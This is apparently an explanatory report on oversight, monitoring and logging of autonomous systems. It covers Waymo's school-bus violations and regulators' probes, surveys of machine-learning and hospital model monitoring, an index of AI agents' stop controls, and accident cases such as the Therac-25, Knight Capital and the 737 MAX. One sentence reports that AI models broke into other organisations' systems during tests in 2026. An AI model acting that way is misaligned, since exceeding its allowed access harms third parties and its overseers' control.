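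A rule requiring companies to hand over complete video and vehicle data, rather than choose which parts to describe, would leave less to the judgement of staff who fear losing a permit. Better logging would not have changed what Cruise told regulators, and neither would protection like that offered to pilots, because it excludes accidents.

### Setting a limit in advance

When a company finds a single violation in its data, its engineers have to decide whether it is a rare lapse or evidence that the system is worse than they thought. To decide, they can use a safety performance indicator, which pairs an assumption from the safety case (the company's written argument that its system is acceptably safe) with a measured rate and a limit. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, calls for such indicators.

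Take a robotaxi fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week. The figures here are invented.

- The assumption is that a car stays behind a bus until the bus has retracted its stop arm.
- The measured rate is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses that the cars meet.
- The limit is one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters.

A fleet exactly at the limit would average one violation every five weeks, or *m* = 0.4 in two weeks. At that rate, the probability of three or more violations in two weeks is 1 − *e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2), or about 0.8 per cent. If the company finds three in two weeks, either the fleet has been very unlucky or it is exceeding the limit, and the engineers should investigate before anyone gets hurt.

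The same limit determines how long engineers must check a fix. If the true rate were still one in 10,000, the fleet would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. Engineers would therefore need about 15 weeks without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower.

The indicator depends on what the software detects. If the software mistakes a school bus for a lorry, it may record neither the encounter nor the violation, so engineers need a second source of data, such as a camera on the bus.

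### Waymo and the school buses

The school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, the district searched its recordings and found similar violations by Waymo cars. Its bus drivers had reported none of them, a district police officer says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

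NHTSA also learned of the problem from outside the company. There had been no crash, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October, cites a media report as the reason for it. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

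Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September and says that the company's own field monitoring identified it. The report does not say when staff recognised its importance. In October, engineers studying an increase in such events traced them to a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. New software had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop for a bus, wrongly decide that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road.

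On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December. The recall required no further work from Waymo, which owned the vehicles and had already repaired them.

The school district had reason to doubt that Waymo's software updates had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and in one of these a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still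 in the road. Those five are weak evidence against the new software, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a twentieth violation on 1 December, which is stronger evidence because it happened after that date.

The district offered to help test the cars. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, it lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for four hours in early December, and afterwards recorded two or three more violations. Such a test can expose a gross fault but would probably miss a rare one. A car that illegally passes one bus in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of completing 200 trials without a mistake. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. That was five more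 in eight weeks, well below the earlier rate, though school holidays account for part of the drop.

Some of these violations may have had other causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it had found, while the district counted 19 violations, although the two counts cover slightly different dates. The violation on 12 January followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, so software that no longer tried to get out of a bus's way could not have prevented it. NTSB investigators are also examining an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

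Waymo also had to decide whether to keep driving while it looked for a complete fix. The district had asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but the company refused. Its chief safety officer says in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

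Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses illegally, a little over 7,000 times a year. Comparing them with Waymo would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide that number for each of its cars and to explain how it first learned of each incident. It also required video from 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, and an explanation of the software's decision. Waymo could face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not answer fully. Such a request gives investigators much more of the information they need than a crash form does, but NHTSA sent it only after the Atlanta video had appeared.

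Waymo did restrict its service over another fault. In 2026, after problems around roadworks, it limited motorway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to motorways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). A ban on driving in Austin during school-run hours would have affected more everyday trips, which may explain why the company did not impose one. Koopman asks what criteria companies use for such decisions and whether outsiders should have a say.

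On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin district's published counts, 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and five more by mid-January, do not show such a majority, so NHTSA must have used later incidents, reports from elsewhere or Waymo's own records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate rose or fell.

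Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera. At the previous autumn's rate, those cameras would have caught about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. The evidence is weaker for Atlanta, where, as Koopman notes, reports depend on someone seeing the car. The query could still show that the November fix failed and a later change worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which may include software faults and wrong answers from remote staff.

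## How much developers and operators invest

Waymo found the cause of its school-bus violations because it had engineers who could study the fleet's records. No company or public body appears to publish regular audited figures for spending on feedback, monitoring and logging. This is partly because the wages of an engineer who adds a log message, the cost of storing the logs and the pay of a supervisor who watches a screen usually fall under different budgets. Some companies also keep related figures secret, as Waymo did when Senator Markey asked how often its remote staff intervene.

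Researchers have recorded which oversight measures exist rather than how much they cost. For example, they check whether anyone monitors a system or whether a product has a documented way to stop it. These records are a poor guide to spending, because a company with an unused $500 dashboard may count the same as one that pays staff to monitor its system overnight.

### Machine-learning systems in use

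Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, report a survey from early 2022. They asked people who build machine-learning systems what share of the deployed projects they had seen included model monitoring. Of the 160 who answered, a third said less than 20 per cent, and 19 per cent said at least 80 per cent. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) puts the average share at just under 39 per cent. Its other figures are almost identical, so it probably uses the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation.

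The results are less precise than they look. Zimelewicz and colleagues give the one-third figure a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point. That margin seems to reflect how many times they resampled the answers by computer rather than how many people they asked. With 160 answers, the usual margin would be about seven points either way, and even that assumes a random sample. The researchers sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media, and more answers came from Brazil than from any other country. Respondents were also estimating from memory.

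*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 per cent of 91 practitioners monitored their systems in use. This looks much more encouraging than the 2022 survey, but the two results do not establish a trend because the later survey asked a yes-or-no question. An engineer who monitors one system in ten would answer "yes" to that question and "less than 20 per cent" in the 2022 survey. The researchers also recruited most participants through LinkedIn, where people interested in monitoring may have been more willing to reply.

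About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had run into problems with a live system, compared with about half of those who did not monitor. Monitoring may have revealed faults that the others missed, or earlier faults may have persuaded people to start monitoring. The group that did not monitor had only about 20 people, so the gap could also be due to chance.

Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it took to find and fix a problem. About 40 per cent of respondents said it took at least three days, and for some it took more than a week.

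The 31 people who described the difficulties of monitoring complained most about overhead. They had to learn and adapt the tools, deal with false alarms, and pay for storage, computing and labelled data. Setting up the monitoring was the next most common complaint. Zimelewicz and colleagues had also found that people struggled to choose measurements and often had to build their own tools. This set-up work is hardest on small teams, and two-thirds of Naveed and colleagues' respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer.

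Robot developers can avoid some of that expense because ROS, a widely used set of software tools for robots, has logging built in, according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024). Recording a robot's data and playing it back is one of the most common ways to test such robots. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep logs before anyone raises safety concerns, though they may record much less once the robot is working for a customer. Ouatiti and colleagues found that people who delegate programming to AI agents seldom ask for logs.

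### American hospitals

The American Hospital Association's survey has a stronger sample. The association invites every hospital in the country to take part, about half respond, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest. The survey covers predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Most of these models inform staff decisions rather than act for long periods by themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about autonomous systems.

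Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had evaluated models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. A model that works well elsewhere may fail on a hospital's own patients, so local checks matter even when the supplier has tested it.

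Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) that checks became more thorough the following year. The table gives the percentage of hospitals using predictive models.

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63 | 71 | 11 | 15 |
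| Bias | 44 | 57 | 17 | 21 |
| Monitoring or evaluation after introduction | Not asked | 58 | 20 | 18 |

The "don't know" answers are revealing because the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a doctor who notices a strange prediction may not know whom to tell. However, three-quarters of hospitals said several people or groups were accountable for evaluation, so another department may be monitoring the models.

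*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models were not connected to their electronic records. In this wider group, 53 per cent monitored most or all of their models after introducing them. About 47 per cent did all three checks for most of their models, and 33 per cent did none. Since most hospitals fell into one of these two groups, the decision to run these checks may depend more on whether a hospital has staff for the work than on the risk of each model. Of the hospitals that did none of the checks, 28 per cent were already using generative AI.

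The hospitals gave all these answers themselves, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a daily check to an annual meeting. Gaube and colleagues list available time among the conditions for effective oversight, but a hospital's "yes" does not show how many hours anyone spends on it.

Money seems to matter. Local checks were more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or had developed their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Nong's team suggested that a hospital might skip the checks because of cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, a belief that nobody requires them or an underestimate of the possible harm. Only the last reason resembles Shneiderman's explanation. A hospital that was worried about its models might still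 skip the checks because it had no data scientist.

### AI agents on sale and in use

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protection against harmful actions, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of entries with nothing public was highest for business platforms, at 66 per cent, and lowest for chat products, at 44 per cent.

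The results for monitoring and control were mixed. Ten agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions, and another six showed only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that could act unattended did not. On some business platforms, a customer could stop one misbehaving agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the deployment.

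Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so a missing entry may mean only that a company had not published the information. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers supplied substantive comments. Companies that sell to businesses may describe their controls to customers in private. The entries may also overstate a product's controls, because a stop button counts as documented even if it takes a minute to work.

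Companies that use agents appear to invest more in oversight than these documents suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or trial use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent of respondents relied on people to check the agent's output. Some of the teams interviewed let the agent recommend a repair but had an engineer carry it out. Others used software to score each answer, then sent the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest to experts.

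These practices use expensive staff time. At $100 an hour, a three-minute check costs $5, or $50,000 over 10,000 tasks. The teams said running the models cost a negligible amount compared with experts' wages, so pressure to save money would fall on the checks rather than the software.

The 74 per cent figure is based on only 31 answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 86 per cent. The sample also favours successful agents, because Pan and colleagues analysed only those that had reached at least trial use. They recruited people mainly through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own contacts. Companies may have relaxed the step limits since then, because agents can now work for longer.

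The two studies can both be right because they cover different products. The index describes general-purpose agents that companies sell to others. About half of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly served the company's own employees, so a company that spent less on checks would itself suffer from the agents' mistakes.

### A sum for deciding what to spend

A company that wants to limit its losses should pay for monitoring if the annual cost is below

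*p* × *L* × *a*

where *p* is the probability of a serious failure in a year, *L* is the loss it would cause and *a* is the share of that loss that monitoring would avoid. Suppose the probability is 1 per cent, the loss is $50 million and monitoring would avoid half of it. The company should then be willing to pay up to $250,000 a year (0.01 × $50 million × 0.5). A designer who believes that the probability is 0.1 per cent will stop at $25,000.

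This arithmetic illustrates Shneiderman's claim. If the word "autonomous" makes a designer think that failure is a tenth as likely as it is, the monitoring budget falls to a tenth of what it should be, even if every later step is done carefully. The arithmetic is not evidence that the word has this effect, and the surveys did not measure what designers believed about their systems.

Experience only slowly corrects a designer's mistaken belief that a system is reliable. A system with a 1 per cent chance of failure each year has a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without a failure. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. Ten years without a failure are therefore almost as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, though the designer may well take them as proof of reliability. An operator of 100 independent systems learns faster, since the chance of a year without any failure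 is 37 per cent at the higher rate and 90 per cent at the lower one. Logs of near misses also help, because they provide more events to count.

The share of the loss avoided, *a*, is often the hardest number to estimate. If drivers who watch the road still fail to brake, or reviewers approve most of the dangerous commands they see, *a* may be closer to one-tenth than one-half. The company should then pay at most $50,000 a year. Low spending on human supervisors could therefore reflect a sensible judgement that they would not help, provided the company spends the money on something that would.

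### Mars Polar Lander

For a log, *a* can be zero in the accident the log records, because the benefit comes later. On 3 December 1999, for example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to enter the Martian atmosphere. It could not transmit data during the descent, so controllers had to wait for a signal after the landing, and they never received one.

The project had left out this transmission to save money, because its policy was to pay only for things that helped the spacecraft land. Descent data would not have helped, since a signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the landing would have succeeded or failed by then. The project's managers were right to spend nothing on the transmission if they considered only their own mission.

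A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to work out the cause from designs and tests. It concluded that the spacecraft's legs had probably jolted as they unfolded, and that the sensors had registered the jolt as a landing. The software would have stored the false signal and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. But the board could not rule out other failures. With even a basic record of height and engine thrust, it could have checked whether the engines stopped early.

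The board considered the omission defensible for the project but not for NASA's wider Mars programme, which had to design its next lander without knowing for certain what had destroyed this one. The twin rovers that landed in 2004 did send signals during their descent. A company with a single product is in a similar position to the lander's project team, because much of what it learns from a fatal accident may benefit its competitors.

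### Who bears the loss

The calculation also assumes that the company pays for the whole loss. Shneiderman reminded designers that they were legally liable for their systems, but acknowledged that contracts and licence agreements might limit that liability. If the company in the example pays for only a fifth of the loss, customers or strangers bear the rest, and the most it is worth the company spending is lower.

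| Designer's estimate of annual failure | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | $25,000 | $5,000 |

A company can therefore underinvest even if its designers judge the risk correctly. If they also underestimate it tenfold, the company will spend a fiftieth of what would be worthwhile for everyone affected.

The loss from a system's mistake can fall on someone other than its operator. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with a clinician, while the hospital still filled the slot. Instead of double-booking, the health system chose to offer the patients flexible times,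 video appointments and help with transport.

The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that in 2023 hospitals were less likely to evaluate predictive models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. Billing was also the fastest-growing use. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive models, the share applying them to billing rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2024.

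In the 2022 survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents monitored a model's inputs and outputs, but only 13 per cent monitored its fairness. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners watched accuracy and response time far more often than fairness or privacy. One explanation is that a slow system loses customers quickly, while people whom an unfair system rejects may never find out why. Another is that response time is easier to measure than fairness.

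Liability can shift some of the loss back to the company. The verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash gives any maker of driver-assistance software reason to put a higher value on *L*. But liability can also discourage detailed logging. A detailed record may prove that either the driver or the software was at fault, so a company that expects it to implicate the software may choose to record less unless the law requires a detailed record.

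Legal mandates also help where the benefit of a record goes to competitors or future passengers. But they have to require useful information in the logs, because a company with no other reason to keep them will probably buy the cheapest logging system that complies. Requirements can also take effect late, as with the European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI.

### Where companies invest without being forced

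Some industries spend heavily on oversight. Airlines pay for flight recorders, analysts and years of simulator training. The law requires much of this, but American airlines also search flight data voluntarily. Waymo pays for remote assistants for its autonomous cars, and OpenAI pays for the computing power to monitor GPT-6 Astra.

American car makers fit event recorders in nearly all new cars even though no federal rule requires it, but they resisted a longer recording period. This suggests that companies readily add a log when they can use existing equipment, such as a car's airbag module, and resist when logging requires new engineering and testing.

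Many software companies need logs for their own business. A provider that charges per use of a model has to count each use, and Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners track their spending with the provider's dashboard and billing data. Developers also study records of real use to improve their products. These practices are good evidence that companies don't generally neglect logging, but a log kept for billing may be useless after an accident. It might record that an agent processed 40,000 words at 14:02 but not that the agent was editing the live map.

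### Spending after failures

Companies often spend more once something has gone wrong. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. In August 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to alignment and security work. If each engineer costs an assumed $400,000 a year, their time costs $60 million a year. That expense would be justified if it prevented one $600 million loss in ten years.

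Such increases can be justified even if the company had spent enough before, because a failure provides new information about the risk. Suppose a designer thinks the annual chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The average is 0.55 per cent, which in the earlier example justifies spending up to $137,500. If the system then fails in its first year, the higher rate becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, the average rises to about 0.92 per cent, and the justified spending limit rises to roughly $230,000.

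A stronger case for earlier neglect needs evidence that the company already had the information. Uber did have it, because before the crash its own video reviews had shown operators breaking the phone policy.

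## Failures of aircraft, medical machines, vehicles and trading software

One company's records, such as Uber's video reviews, cannot show how common a type of failure is elsewhere. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting many failures and sorting them by cause. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) and Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) did this for American military drones. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) does the same for ground robots used by soldiers and rescue teams. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analyses reports that companies testing automated cars filed in California. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles.

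| Collection | Period | Sample | How the researchers coded it | Most relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and colleagues | 1995–2003 | 56 Army drone accidents | Levels of human error | Human error in 32 per cent |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues | 1994–2003 | 221 drone mishaps, all services | Levels of human error | Human causes in 60 per cent |
| Carlson and Murphy | 1990s to early 2000s | 10 studies of 15 robot models | Physical or human cause, then the part that failed | Control system in 54 per cent in one study |
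| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014–2017 | 5,328 disengagements, 42 accidents | Companies' written explanations | Machine learning in 64 per cent of disengagements |
| Abdel-Aty and Ding | 2016–2022 | 2,100 crashes with automation, 35,113 without | Conditions of the crash | None for interface or supervision |

None of the five studies has a category for missing records, and only the two drone studies come close to measuring poor displays. Both drone studies used a scheme that groups causes under the operator's actions, the conditions behind them, supervision and the wider organisation. Their results still differ by almost a factor of two, perhaps because one covered only the Army and the services flew different aircraft with differently trained crews. "Supervision" in this scheme means commanders' supervision of crews, so neither study gives a share for operators who monitored an aircraft badly.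 In the Air Force, Tvaryanas and colleagues found that operator errors were associated with problems in the technological environment, a category that includes displays and automation.

The robots that Carlson and Murphy studied ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. People drove most of them by remote control, so the study is weak evidence about autonomy, but it is relevant to feedback. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were among the common causes of failure, so an operator could lose sight of a robot that was otherwise working.

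In California, companies recorded a disengagement only when the driver or the software noticed a problem, so a hazard that both missed went unrecorded unless the car hit something. Data on such hazards would be the most useful here. Banerjee and colleagues studied cars that are now outdated, and they relied on the companies' own explanations, some of which were too vague to classify.

Abdel-Aty and Ding studied a newer and larger sample. Vehicles with automation had lower odds of an accident than human-driven ones in most conditions, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. Without mileage data, these odds describe the mix of crashes rather than how often the vehicles crash. The sample also combines driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance, and the two need quite different oversight.

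An investigation, unlike a category in a table, can show how a failure unfolded. Three cases are detailed enough to establish what people assumed was reliable, what the operator saw, whether anyone could stop the system, and what investigators could learn from its records.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

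The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at nearly full strength.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the company relied mainly on software, most of which one programmer had written. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The company put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and didn't justify the number.

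On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the settings as verified. When she switched on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

The operator's manual did not explain the code. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The machine had also classed the fault as only a pause, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did. The patient was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.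 Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

An accurate dose reading could have prevented the second dose, though no stop button could have prevented the first, which lasted less than a second. An accurate reading could also have kept the machine out of use three weeks later, when another patient in Tyler received an overdose after the same operator made the same correction. That patient died within a month. In July 1985, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had tried five times to treat a patient because the display kept showing that the machine had delivered no dose.

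The operators had learned to disregard the machine's error messages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator's training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment completely. The company instead reduced the number of times an operator could continue treatment from five to three.

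The machine kept no internal record that could distinguish a faulty sensor from faulty software. In the first accident, in Georgia, the treatment printout was also switched off. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It replaced the mechanism and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety. Hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason for not suspecting the machine when one of their patients developed burns. Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, uncovered the cause of the overdoses there by having the operator repeat what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not reproduce the fault until he explained that they had to type fast. A log of keystrokes with their times would have recorded the typing speed from the start.

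Leveson and Turner nevertheless describe the user interface as a side issue. They give more weight to AECL's overconfidence in software, its removal of the interlocks, its poor software engineering and its failure to follow up reports. The best evidence for their ranking comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software error but kept its interlocks. At the University of Chicago, students who edited the settings in unusual ways kept blowing the machine's fuses, but the protective circuits never let the beam reach anyone. The operators there had no better explanation of the fault than those in Tyler, where the machine lacked these interlocks and the same error killed people.

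The case partly fits Shneiderman's claim, because belief in the software's reliability came before the loss of protection. But the Therac-25 is only a borderline example of an autonomous system, because a person started every treatment. AECL also saved money by not duplicating hardware. Three decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

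### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker handling about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without anyone directing each trade. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the SEC, the American markets regulator, sets out the sequence. In the days before the failure, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and it never retested the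 function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending trades for orders that Knight had already filled.

Knight had put its safeguards in front of the router and assumed the router would pass orders on correctly. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those going in.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding them into the firm's monitoring could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but it depends on how many harmless emails of the same kind staff received on an ordinary day, which the SEC's order does not specify.

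Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not show the account's limit or sound an alert when the account exceeded it. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a given position had come from. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

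The account had a nominal limit of $2 million, and the unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed the limit in about one second. An automatic cut-off could have reacted that quickly, while a person could at best have limited the loss to a few minutes' worth. In 1983, Bainbridge had proposed that industrial processes shut down automatically when they detect a failure, provided that stopping does no damage. Knight already had a loss-triggered automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

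Knight's records were far better than AECL's. Investigators could tell which server had failed, what it had sent, and when each email had gone out. The records didn't help during the 45 minutes because nobody could search them fast enough to find the cause.

Poor deployment deserves at least as much blame as poor monitoring. The SEC noted that a second technician's check could have caught the missed server and prevented the incident. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013), so no court has tested them.

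### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

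Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* puts the deaths at 346. The headline refers to the *Final Committee Report* of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, which is highly critical of Boeing.

Boeing relied on the pilots as well as the sensor, assuming that a crew would recognise an erroneous activation and counter it within about four seconds. Fortune (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

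Boeing intended every MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, so it was missing from over 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and did not tell the airlines. A year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. Both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration considered the alert not critical to safety.

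On the Lion Air flight, the data recorder registered a difference of about 21 degrees between the two angle-of-attack sensors from the take-off run onwards, but the pilots saw nothing that identified the faulty sensor. They did see several other warnings, including alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, while the control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface, but they never used them. A different crew had recognised what was happening on the same aircraft the previous night and used the switches, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They then flew on to Jakarta by hand. On the next flight, the captain countered MCAS repeatedly with the trim switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who did not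 trim enough. By the end the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of up to 46 kilograms.

The handover between the two flights failed partly because the written record was poor. The first captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking control column, the tail surface moving by itself or the switches he had used to stop it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, argues that he would most likely have logged a sensor alert if one had appeared. Engineers would then have followed a procedure that checks the sensor's readings. Instead, they followed one for altitude errors, which could not find the fault.

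The missing alert therefore mattered most on the ground the night before. This does not apply to the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, which had no known fault until its sensor failed just after take-off. An alert might have helped that crew identify the sensor, but they had about six minutes and were already dealing with other warnings. They cut the power to the tail motor at one point, but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at high speed, and they switched the power back on.

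Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. A Florida workshop had supplied a miscalibrated sensor, and the photographs said to show Lion Air's test of it were of a different aircraft. The first officer took about four minutes to find a checklist that he should have begun from memory. Controllers, who did not know how serious the problem was, gave the crew eight heading changes. The investigators also found that the crew had not discussed the previous flight's faults before departure.

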